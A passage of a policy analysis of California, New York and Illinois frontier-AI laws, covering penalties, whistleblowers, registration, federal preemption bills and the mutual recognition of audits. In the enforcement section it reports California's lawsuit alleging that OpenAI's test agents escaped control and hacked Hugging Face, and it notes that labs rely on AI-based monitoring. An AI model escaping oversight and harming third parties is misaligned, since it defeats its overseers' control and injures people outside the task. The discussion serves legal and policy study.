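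General laws fill part of this gap. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the attorney general and some local prosecutors to sue over any unlawful business practice, and New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A legislature that wants a more direct remedy could extend the penalty section to every frontier developer, with a lower cap for smaller ones, without changing the shared duties.

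### Penalizing broken promises

Penalties transfer best across jurisdictions when they are based on a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The attorney general doesn't need to supply a technical standard, because the company has written one. The Federal Trade Commission has used this method since the late 1990s, treating companies that break their own privacy policies as deceiving their customers.

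Critics object that the rule rewards vague promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. The group argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release.

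The dispute shows how unclear drafting can protect a developer. If a court accepts any plausible reading of a framework, the company that wrote it will rarely lose. Contract law has an old answer, which is to read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. A milder version would suit a safety law better, since a harsh one would give companies another reason to promise less:

> If a commitment in a framework is unclear, it means what a reasonable reader would have taken it to mean on the day the developer published it.

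This wouldn't help with a phrase like "may consider", which is clear but creates no commitment. Only a rule about what frameworks must contain can fix that.

### Enforcement in California so far

As of early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. Its lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack relies on older laws. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control over its model testing, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

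The last allegation is close to the breach that SB 53 penalizes. Under the older laws, though, a court can also order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for money. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, under that law and a related one on false advertising. A state that copies SB 53 should check its own consumer law, which may provide stronger sanctions.

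The complaint also suggests that officials may learn little without an investigation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SB 53 doesn't penalize an inadequate answer to a subpoena, while the European Commission can fine a company for that.

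OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Reporting deadlines that run from discovery give a company with poor monitoring more time than a careful one. The problem could be widespread. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on prompts, to monitor or restrain the models they test. A legislature could instead start the deadline when the developer "learned or reasonably should have learned" of the incident.

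Four nonprofits have also gone to court, seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, though the California Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation's spending to counter a harmful practice can count as such a loss.

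Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty. But in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed an unfair competition claim based on a statute that gave private citizens no right to sue. Someone could therefore try to enforce SB 53's duties through an unfair competition claim for an injunction. The New York and Illinois acts disclaim any private right of action, while SB 53 has no such disclaimer for its main duties. If a California court allowed such a claim, the consequences of a violation would differ more between the states than their penalty clauses suggest.

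### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored its framework. In California, a safety employee who suffers retaliation need only show, on the balance of probabilities, that a protected disclosure contributed to it. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins and order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal.

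Illinois copied California's whistleblower prohibitions and duties, including an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to whoever used it, but not its remedies. The Illinois act's penalty section doesn't mention the whistleblower rules, and no part of the act gives individuals a right to sue. An engineer in Chicago whose employer fires her for warning the attorney general would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which does let employees sue. Nothing in the frontier act penalizes a company that never sets up the anonymous channel. Legislators who copy these provisions should also copy California's remedies.

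New York's act has no whistleblower rules, so whistleblowers rely on the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report a violation or a substantial danger to public health or safety. The law requires employers to post a notice of these rights, but not to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### Registration and fees

New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A private company must list anyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former owners from the past five years, while a public company lists only majority owners. Each state's agency publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

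Registration lets outsiders see which companies consider themselves covered, which thresholds alone don't show, and ask about the ones that are missing. It also gives a distant regulator a named person to contact. An agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, after a hearing and without going to court. At that rate, a company would owe $1 million after almost three years.

Registered developers pay the cost of administering the law in "pro rata" shares, but neither act states what the shares are proportional to. If an office cost $3 million a year and six developers registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If shares were proportional to revenue, a company with 60% of the combined revenue would pay $1.8 million and one with 1% would pay $30,000. Revenue is the fairer basis, and a legislature that copies the clause should specify it.

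### How far a state's law can reach

New York's act covers a frontier model only if at least some of its development, deployment or operation takes place in the state. The main chapter of California's SB 53 has no such limit, and Illinois mentions its territory only in the registration section. California courts presume that the legislature did not intend a statute to govern conduct outside the state, and Illinois courts presume much the same. But a company still has to guess which conduct a judge would treat as inside the state.

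The US Constitution also limits what states can regulate. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce, a doctrine called the *dormant Commerce Clause*. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states, which supply nearly all the pork Californians eat.

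All nine justices refused to strike down a law merely because it has large practical effects outside the state. The main test is whether a law discriminates against out-of-state business. The producers also lost, by five votes to four, on their argument that the burden on trade clearly outweighed the benefits to California. However, six justices accepted that courts can still weigh burdens against benefits in at least some such cases, and five thought that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The Court left room to challenge laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state.

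The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's territorial limit makes its law more likely to survive such a challenge. That seems right, because the limit removes the argument that New York regulates models with no connection to the state. But the advantage is probably small, since a California court could reach the same result by reading SB 53 narrowly. Both states are also in a good position on burdens, because publishing documents costs far less than the barn rebuilding at issue in *Ross*. A state that required particular safeguards in training would be more vulnerable, since a developer could not easily confine them to one state.

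New York's law has a weakness that California's doesn't, because its research exemption covers accredited colleges and universities "in New York state". A Massachusetts university that released a frontier model in New York would have duties that a New York university would escape. The dormant Commerce Clause mainly forbids this kind of discrimination in favour of in-state institutions, and the Supreme Court applied it to nonprofits in a 1997 case about a summer camp in Maine. No university is likely to sue soon, because training a frontier model costs too much. Still, a legislature that wants the exemption should offer it to universities everywhere.

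New York's limit also weakens the coverage of unreleased models. If a company trains a model in Texas and uses it only there, New York's act doesn't apply until some part of the development, deployment or operation takes place in New York, even if the company plans to sell the model there the following month. An employee working on the model from Manhattan might be enough, because the act covers development "in part". A new state, particularly one with no developers of its own, could write the connection more carefully:

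> This Act applies to a frontier developer that does business in this State, with respect to each frontier model that it trains, uses or makes available in this State, or intends to make available in this State.

The last phrase carries more constitutional risk than New York's wording because it covers conduct outside the state before a sale. That conduct still has a real connection to the state, since the company does business there and the product is on its way there. The European rule is simpler but applies later, once a provider places a model on the EU market. It covers providers wherever they are based, and most of those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

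### Several penalties for one act

A single breach of a developer's framework violates all three state laws, and none of them requires a court to consider penalties imposed in another state. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy does not prevent duplicate penalties, because it concerns criminal punishment and treats each state as a separate government. The duplication does little harm at present, and it makes up for low caps on penalties. If all 50 states adopted New York's figures, a first breach would cost up to $50 million and a later one up to $150 million.

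States are already running duplicate investigations. After the Hugging Face hack, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces a separate subpoena, and California pursued its own. Neither Alabama nor Pennsylvania has a frontier AI law, so attorneys general can act on these incidents, alone or together, under their existing powers.

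When states act jointly, they usually reach one settlement and divide the money. In 2022, for example, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over its tracking of users' locations. A joint settlement protects a company only from the states that join, however. California did not join and obtained another $93 million from Google in 2023.

Crediting one state's penalty against another's would be more certain, but an automatic credit would let a company settle cheaply with the friendliest state and reduce what it owes elsewhere. A better clause would leave the amount to the court:

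> In setting a penalty, the court shall consider any penalty that the developer has paid to another State for the same act or omission. The Attorney General may investigate and sue under this Act jointly with the attorneys general of other States, and may share records with them in confidence.

The clause deliberately excludes foreign fines. A European fine could be a hundred times the state maximum, and a developer that had paid one would argue in every later case that it owed the state nothing.

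## Preemption and clauses that accept federal compliance

Joint settlements can limit duplicate penalties, but Congress could remove the duplicate duties by displacing the state laws. *Preemption* is the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's. In the United States it rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. States use a similar power over their cities. California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier AI laws expecting that a federal law might follow.

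### How a higher law displaces a lower one

*Express preemption* happens when a statute names the lower laws it displaces. *Implied preemption* is a court's inference that Congress meant to displace state law, though the statute does not say so. Courts draw that inference if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. They also draw it if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate, in which case even a state law that matches the federal one is preempted. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state crime of not carrying federal immigration papers, even though federal law already required people to carry them.

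A federal law that lets states set stricter rules is a *floor*. For example, many states set a minimum wage above the federal one. A federal law that forbids stricter state rules is a *ceiling*. The federal meat inspection law bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and in 2012 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California's rules on how slaughterhouses treat pigs that cannot walk.

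A *savings clause* lists the state laws that a federal act leaves alone. A court can still block one of those laws if it finds an implied conflict with federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal car safety act expressly preserved lawsuits under state law, but the Supreme Court blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. A *sunset* ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. State law normally stays on the books while a federal law displaces it, so it can take effect again when the federal provision expires.

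The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot directly order states not to legislate, and that a preemption clause must belong to a federal law governing private conduct. A ban on state AI laws would therefore be open to challenge if it stood alone, and much easier to defend if Congress attached it to federal duties for developers.

SB 53 says that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true anyway. A less noticed clause has more effect. According to AGORA's copy, the act also yields where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract barred a company from telling outsiders about a military model's failures, the company could argue that it need not report them to California. New York and Illinois did not copy this clause. A new state should think hard before copying it, because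 a federal body and a developer could use it to contract out of a state safety duty without a vote in Congress.

### States and their cities

SB 53 bars local rules adopted since the start of 2025 only if they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city could still regulate the same companies' electricity use or handling of personal data, and its general business rules would continue to apply to them.

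Illinois went further by making the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State." The state's constitution gives larger cities and some others *home rule*, which lets them govern their own affairs without asking the legislature for each power, unless the legislature expressly takes a subject back. The Illinois General Assembly's act does this and cites the part of the constitution that allows it. This preemption has no cut-off date and is not limited to catastrophic risk, so a Chicago ordinance on frontier models and copyright would also fail.

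New York's act has no clause on city rules, so a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to leave cities no room to regulate the subject. The act's statement that its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws would help a city that wanted its own rule. New York City could plausibly adopt one, since it has already regulated hiring software. A fourth state that wants a single rule should copy California's wording, which displaces little local law beyond what the state's own rules replace.

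### The three equivalence clauses

Each of the three acts has an *equivalence clause*, which lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard. The state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets certain conditions, and the developer declares that it will follow that document instead. From then on, failing to meet the federal standard breaches state law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
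|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate? | It may, by regulation | It may, by regulation | It shall, on its website |
| Incident reporting at least substantially equivalent | Required | Required | Required |
| Aimed at catastrophic risk | Required | Required | Required, in ways substantially equivalent to the act |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Required |
| What the developer is excused from | The incident-reporting section | The incident-reporting subdivision | The whole act |
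| Copies to the state | None | Yes, at the same time as the federal report | None |
| How the arrangement ends | Developer or agency withdraws | Developer or agency withdraws | Developer withdraws |

California's version could leave state officials unaware of incidents. A company that took the federal route would still send the Office of Emergency Services its summaries of internal-use risk, but it would not have to report incidents there, so the state would depend on the federal government to tell it about an incident in San Francisco. The New York State Senate's text solves this with one sentence requiring that the state receive copies of incident reports, and any state that borrows the federal-compliance clause should include that sentence.

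In both states the clause also excuses the developer from having to give the 24-hour warning to police or other authorities. An agency should therefore refuse to designate a federal rule that does not require an emergency warning. Better still, a new statute could leave the warning outside the clause.

The Illinois clause excuses developers from the most obligations but has the hardest conditions to meet. A developer that qualifies is "deemed in compliance with this Act", which covers the framework, the transparency report and the audit as well as incident reports. But all four conditions in section 17 must be met. The federal document must deal with incident reporting, need not require reports to Illinois, must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act, and must require independent audits of both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. A federal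 rule that only required incident reports would satisfy the California and New York clauses but would not excuse developers from any obligation under the Illinois act, including incident reporting.

The clause also leaves unclear how many state duties a company escapes by meeting the federal standard. That standard doesn't have to protect whistleblowers or fund the state's office, yet a company could argue that meeting it ends the company's duties to Illinois to keep an anonymous reporting channel and pay an annual fee. The state would answer that the company complies only "to the extent" that the federal standard covers the subject. The phrase can be read that way, but it can also mean only that the company must keep meeting the standard.

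Illinois also gives its agency no way to end the arrangement. In the other states, the arrangement lapses if the agency revokes its designation. In Illinois, it lasts until the developer withdraws, and if the federal standard becomes too weak, the agency only has to update its website. A developer could therefore claim compliance under a federal rule that the state had already rejected.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* argues that clauses accepting federal compliance make a court less likely to find implied preemption, because they give states a way to ease conflicts with a federal regime. This is persuasive when the complaint is about duplicated paperwork. But the clauses do nothing against express preemption. And if a court decided that Congress had taken over the whole field, the rule that failing to comply with the federal regime also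 breaches state law could hurt the states, as the Arizona case shows.

### What it costs to recognise only Washington

None of the three clauses covers another state's law or another country's. As a result, California could accept a nonbinding federal guidance document but not a report filed under New York's binding statute, even though that statute has the same four triggers, the same four fields and a much shorter deadline.

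Suppose a large developer has one critical safety incident in 2027 and sends its internal-use summaries every quarter. It will file 12 summaries and three incident reports, one of them to two offices. If ten states had the same law, it would file 40 summaries and ten incident reports. One company could easily handle this work. The larger problem is security, because details of a weakness that engineers may not have fixed would go to ten or more offices with different computer systems and records laws. A developer that skipped one of the ten incident reports could also face a separate penalty, even though nine other governments already had the facts.

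Audits would cost more. The Illinois audit tests compliance with the Illinois section, so a second state that copied the text could require its own audit of nearly identical duties, and no agency would have express power to accept the Illinois audit instead.

A broader clause could keep the controls and drop the restriction to federal rules:

> (a) The Agency may designate a law, regulation or guidance document of the United States, or a law of another State, whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those of this section.
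> (b) A frontier developer that declares its intent to follow a designated measure complies with this section while it meets that measure, and shall send the Agency a copy of each report when it files the original.
> (c) This section does not excuse a developer from warning an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
> (d) A designation ends when the Agency withdraws it.

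The agency would judge a law that already exists, which avoids most of the delegation problem that arises when one legislature adopts another's future amendments. The same clause could cover foreign laws, though an agency would first need to be confident in the foreign regulator.

### Could a state designate the White House Accord?

The first federal document that anyone might try to use under a clause accepting federal compliance is close to publication. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

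Voluntary documents can qualify in California and New York, because their clauses cover guidance documents and accept a document that "imposes or states" a suitable standard. The document must be federal, so a text published by a federal body should count, while one written by the companies or their auditors probably would not.

A bigger obstacle is that the coming standards concern internal controls, while both states can designate only a standard for reporting critical safety incidents. Neither state can designate the final text unless it specifies which incidents a company must report and how quickly. If it does, New York would compare the deadline with its own 72 hours and California with its 15 days, so the same document could qualify in only one state.

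The accord provides for auditors, but Illinois's fourth condition is that the document "requires" audits, and a commitment that a company can abandon does not require anything in the ordinary sense of the word. The audits would also have to match the Illinois rules, under which the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report.

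If California or New York designated the standards, its attorney general could enforce a promise made to the White House against any company that opted in. Few companies would have a reason to opt in, because they would be exchanging a four-field form for a standard that might demand more. Illinois offers a real inducement, relief from the whole act, but it is the state least likely to be able to grant it.

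### The executive branch's attempts

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force of government lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws are judged "onerous" also lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

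The order does not displace any state law by itself. A president can act only under the Constitution or a statute, and Congress has not given the president power over state AI rules. The task force must persuade judges that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Against the frontier laws, it would probably argue that they interfere with interstate commerce, as pork producers argued unsuccessfully in 2023.

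On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Agencies can preempt state law through binding regulations if Congress has given them that power, but a policy statement is only the agency's opinion, and courts can reject it.

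This pressure may change state laws even without a court victory. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices before any judge had ruled. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Colorado's legislators had found the act hard to put into practice. Still, a small state considering a frontier law has to weigh the cost of defending it in court and the possible loss of broadband money.

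### The bills in Congress

Jung (2026) concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state AI laws will take bipartisan compromise, even with every branch of the federal government involved. The main attempt at such a compromise comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first text, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft dated 4 June 2026.

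The June draft would have barred states from enacting, keeping in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to the text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The ban would have lasted three years and would not have covered laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal replacement, although the draft itself drew no such distinction.

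The state laws cover both development and deployment. A framework mostly governs what happens before release, so the draft would have displaced that requirement. A transparency report is due when the model is deployed, and many incidents involve models already in use, so a state could have argued for keeping its transparency and incident reporting duties. Internal use is hard to classify as either development or deployment, since a company can use a model heavily without ever releasing it.

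The sunset also had a less obvious drawback. It would have restored states' laws after three years, but states could not have updated them in the meantime. If the compute used for frontier models kept doubling every six months, training runs would be 64 times larger by then, and the restored threshold of 10^26 operations would cover many ordinary models.

The two sponsors and four others introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as the bill is called, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Large developers would need annual compliance audits. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable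 level. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill defines incidents more broadly than the states do. Theft of model weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill defines a large developer as one that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, which would bring in companies that spend heavily but have little revenue.

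Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the areas of risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The bar has no expiry date. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three state acts as its targets, but the bill does not define "new". If it means enacted after the federal law, the three acts survive. If it means additional to federal duties, only the provisions that go beyond those duties are preempted. The sponsors, however, evidently want all three acts displaced in these areas. The meat inspection wording, "in addition to, or different than", would have been clearer because courts have already interpreted it.

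The ban also covers more developers than the federal duties do. The duties would apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but the ban defines a "developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A company with revenue of $2 billion and a model trained with 3×10^25 operations would have no duties under the federal act, and no state could make it report a catastrophe. The Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so any change would leave more developers in that position.

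Yet Section 9 covers only disclosure, auditing and reporting, so it would not preempt some of the strictest rules a state could write. One example is a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, as in California's vetoed SB 1047. A company could still claim an implied conflict with the federal emergency powers, but it would have to win that argument in court. The bill would displace the lighter duties that three states have already enacted but leave room for stricter ones, which no state has enacted.

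The table's entries for H.R. 9925 follow the sponsors' reading of "new", and those for the June draft follow their wish to "federalize" the frontier laws. The last column shows the approach Trahan set out in November.

| State provision | June draft | H.R. 9925 | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives if more protective |
| Duty to follow the framework | Displaced for three years | Unclear, since it is not a disclosure | Survives if more protective |
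| Seven basic items in the transparency report | Could survive | Could survive, since most have little to do with catastrophic risk | Survives if more protective |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Unclear | Displaced | Survives if more protective |
| Incident reports | Could survive for deployed models | Displaced | Survives if more protective |
| Illinois audit | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives if more protective |
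| Registration and fees | Unclear | Probably displaced | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives if more protective |
| General consumer law | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Neither the ban nor the savings clause in H.R. 9925 mentions whistleblowing, so California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would probably stand. The savings clause expressly protects generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, which relies on such laws, could continue. A state that wants its employee protections to survive should put them in its labour code, as California did, and make them work without the rest of its AI act.

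*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. The bill would impose a *duty of care*, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether it would override all of them or only those on catastrophic risk.

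On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only less protective state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published the same day, describes a plan that would also keep stricter state laws. Both proposals are outlines, and any bill still pending will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Broadband Breakfast expects the new Democratic House majority to work from a version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill rewritten along these lines.

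### Ceiling or floor

Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules argue that a developer sells the same model in every state. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the sponsors of H.R. 9925 want national standards in place of a patchwork. Supporters can also argue that one state's voters should not decide what the rest of the country can use. The case for a ceiling is strong for rules on training but weak for documentation requirements, which make up most of what the state laws require.

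The better argument for preemption is that companies may accept heavy federal duties only in return for protection from 50 further state versions. H.R. 9925 provides for licensed verifiers, emergency suspensions and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, all heavier than anything the states have enacted. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and enforce the act, so officials in Ohio or Texas, which have no frontier law now, would gain powers that California's attorney general lacks under SB 53.

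Opponents reply that states can act while Congress debates. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. A federal ceiling would also leave a single regulator, so state legislatures could not fill the gap if an administration chose not to fund the new office or raised the thresholds until almost nobody was covered.

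LawAI, a legal research group, takes a position between the two. In its commentary on the June draft, it urges Congress to legislate soon, because the federal government has had to improvise its response to a frontier model using powers that weren't designed for such models. But it judges that the bill as written would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

The timing in H.R. 9925 strengthens the opponents' case. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange an audit, but Section 9 has no delayed start. California could lose the power to enforce its framework duty on the day the president signed the bill, and for up to a year no U.S. government, state or federal, could require a framework. A ceiling would be much easier to defend if each state duty lapsed only when the matching federal duty began, and only for the developers the federal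 duty covers.

A practical weakness of a floor is that somebody has to decide whether a state law is "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline might be stricter than a federal one, while its trigger might be weaker because it doesn't cover a theft of weights until someone is hurt. Federal health privacy law has the same kind of floor, and courts and regulators apply it by comparing individual provisions instead of whole statutes. New York's deadline would then survive for the incidents its act covers, and the federal trigger would apply to the rest. Companies would have to follow the stricter rule on each point. They could do this for deadlines and documents, but not if two states required incompatible safeguards in training, so Congress could reasonably combine a floor for reporting and transparency with a ceiling for training requirements.

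A federal floor would also give states their first real chance to use their equivalence clauses. H.R. 9925 has broader triggers for incident reporting than the state laws do, so California and New York could designate it if its deadline were short enough. Illinois might be able to designate it too, because the bill requires independent audits. State laws would then remain in force as a backup, but developers would do most of their reporting only once.

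### How the European Union avoids the problem

The EU AI Act is a *regulation*, which applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to enact it. National courts must set aside any national law that conflicts with it. The EU's other main instrument, the *directive*, sets a goal that each country achieves through its own statute, so the NIS2 cybersecurity rules vary between countries. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a member state may not reissue a regulation's text as national law, because that would disguise where the rule came from. France therefore could not lawfully do with the AI Act what New York did with California's text.

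The act mainly sets a ceiling on national rules. According to its preamble, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly authorises them to. Its savings clauses include one that lets countries give workers more protection when employers use AI. The European Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, and one court settles the meaning of the text for all 27 countries.

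A developer therefore has one regulator and one set of duties throughout the EU, while in the United States it faces three of each with only three states legislating. In return, the EU gives up experiments like the Illinois audit, and a mistake in the text stays in force across the union until the EU amends it. The EU's system also depends on a treaty that already ranks EU law above national law. Countries without such a treaty can agree to accept each other's rules but cannot preempt them.

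## Mutual recognition of audits, tests and certificates between countries

Governments have agreed not to repeat each other's checks on radios, medicines, cars and financial contracts, with mixed results. There are few outside checks on frontier AI to recognise yet, since Illinois's audits start in 2028 and outside evaluation under the European Code began only in 2025. But outside checks will probably become the most expensive duty in these laws, and the same few companies will face them in several countries.

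### What one country can accept from another

If a German kettle is sold in the United States, American officials could accept a German laboratory's *test results* and decide for themselves whether the kettle meets American rules. They could instead accept a German body's *certificate* that the kettle meets those rules. They could accept German *rules*, so that any kettle lawful in Germany would also be lawful in the United States. Or they could make a *one-sided finding* that German regulation gives enough protection, with no promise from Germany in return.

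| What the receiving country accepts | Whose rules apply | Who decides that the product or company complies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or inspection results | Its own | Its own regulator | EU–US drug-factory inspections |
| Certificates | Its own, or a shared set | A foreign body | EU–US radio equipment; UN vehicle approvals |
| Rules | The other country's | The other country's authorities | Australia and New Zealand |
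| A whole regime, by one-sided finding | The other country's | The other country's authorities | EU data-protection adequacy |

Test results are useful only if both countries measure the same thing in the same way and trust the laboratory. That trust usually comes from *accreditation*, in which an independent body checks that a laboratory or certifier is competent. For certificates, the foreign certifier must also know the receiving country's rules well enough to apply them. Accepting foreign rules works only between countries that want roughly the same level of safety. A government can make a one-sided finding without an agreement, but it can withdraw the finding, and a court can strike it down. In all four cases, officials need information from their counterparts and the right to stop relying on them.

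### Six sectors in 1998

The United States and the EU signed their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) in May, and it took effect in December. It covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (limits on how much a device interferes with others), electrical safety, recreational boats, drug factories and medical devices. The agreement did not change either side's rules, but in most of these sectors European bodies would check European products against American rules, and American bodies would check American products against European rules.

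Its safeguards are a useful template. Each government chooses and monitors its own testing bodies, and gives 60 days' notice of most rule changes. If one side doubts a body's competence and two joint committees fail to settle the matter in ten days each, that side can have the body suspended. Results from before the suspension normally remain valid. Either side can still pull a dangerous product from its market, provided it tells the other within 15 days.

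The agreement still operates in its two electronics sectors. An American testing body first gets accreditation from one of two approved organisations, then applies to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which nominates it to the European Commission and monitors it afterwards (NIST, *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*). European bodies can similarly gain recognition from the US communications regulator. NIST's checklists now include the EU's newer cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment, so the arrangement has kept up with at least one large rule change.

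The electrical safety annex failed because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would not rely on European governments' assessments of European laboratories, though the agreement called for that. American employers must use electrical equipment approved by laboratories that OSHA has recognised. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008) describes how its staff review each laboratory on site and audit it every year. In January 2003 the EU suspended its side of the annex, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003* (2003) gives OSHA's refusal as one of its reasons.

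The European Commission then asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations of safety, as the EU does for certain electrical products. This system depends on catching bad products after they go on sale, and OSHA had no legal power to recall, ban or confiscate them. OSHA (2010) examined the costs of such a system and its effects on trade, and the agency refused the request that December (Safety+Health, *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*). Orgalim (2023), the European manufacturers' lobby group, was still asking for recognition and counted 37 product categories that need an American laboratory's mark.

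Neither side could show which system was safer. During an earlier consultation, an association of independent laboratories claimed that half of the computing and office products its members tested failed at first, but it didn't explain its survey. An industry group put the defect rate of American computers at 0.2%, but those computers had needed laboratory approval, so the figure didn't measure defects in self-declared products. Regulators of frontier AI would have even less evidence, because they can't compare how often catastrophes occur under two regimes.

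Mutual recognition for medical devices stalled at an earlier step. Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reports that the EU and the United States had not finished formally listing the assessment bodies. The matching agreement that the United States signed with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in 2005 covered only the two electronics sectors and recreational boats.

### How drug-factory inspections restarted

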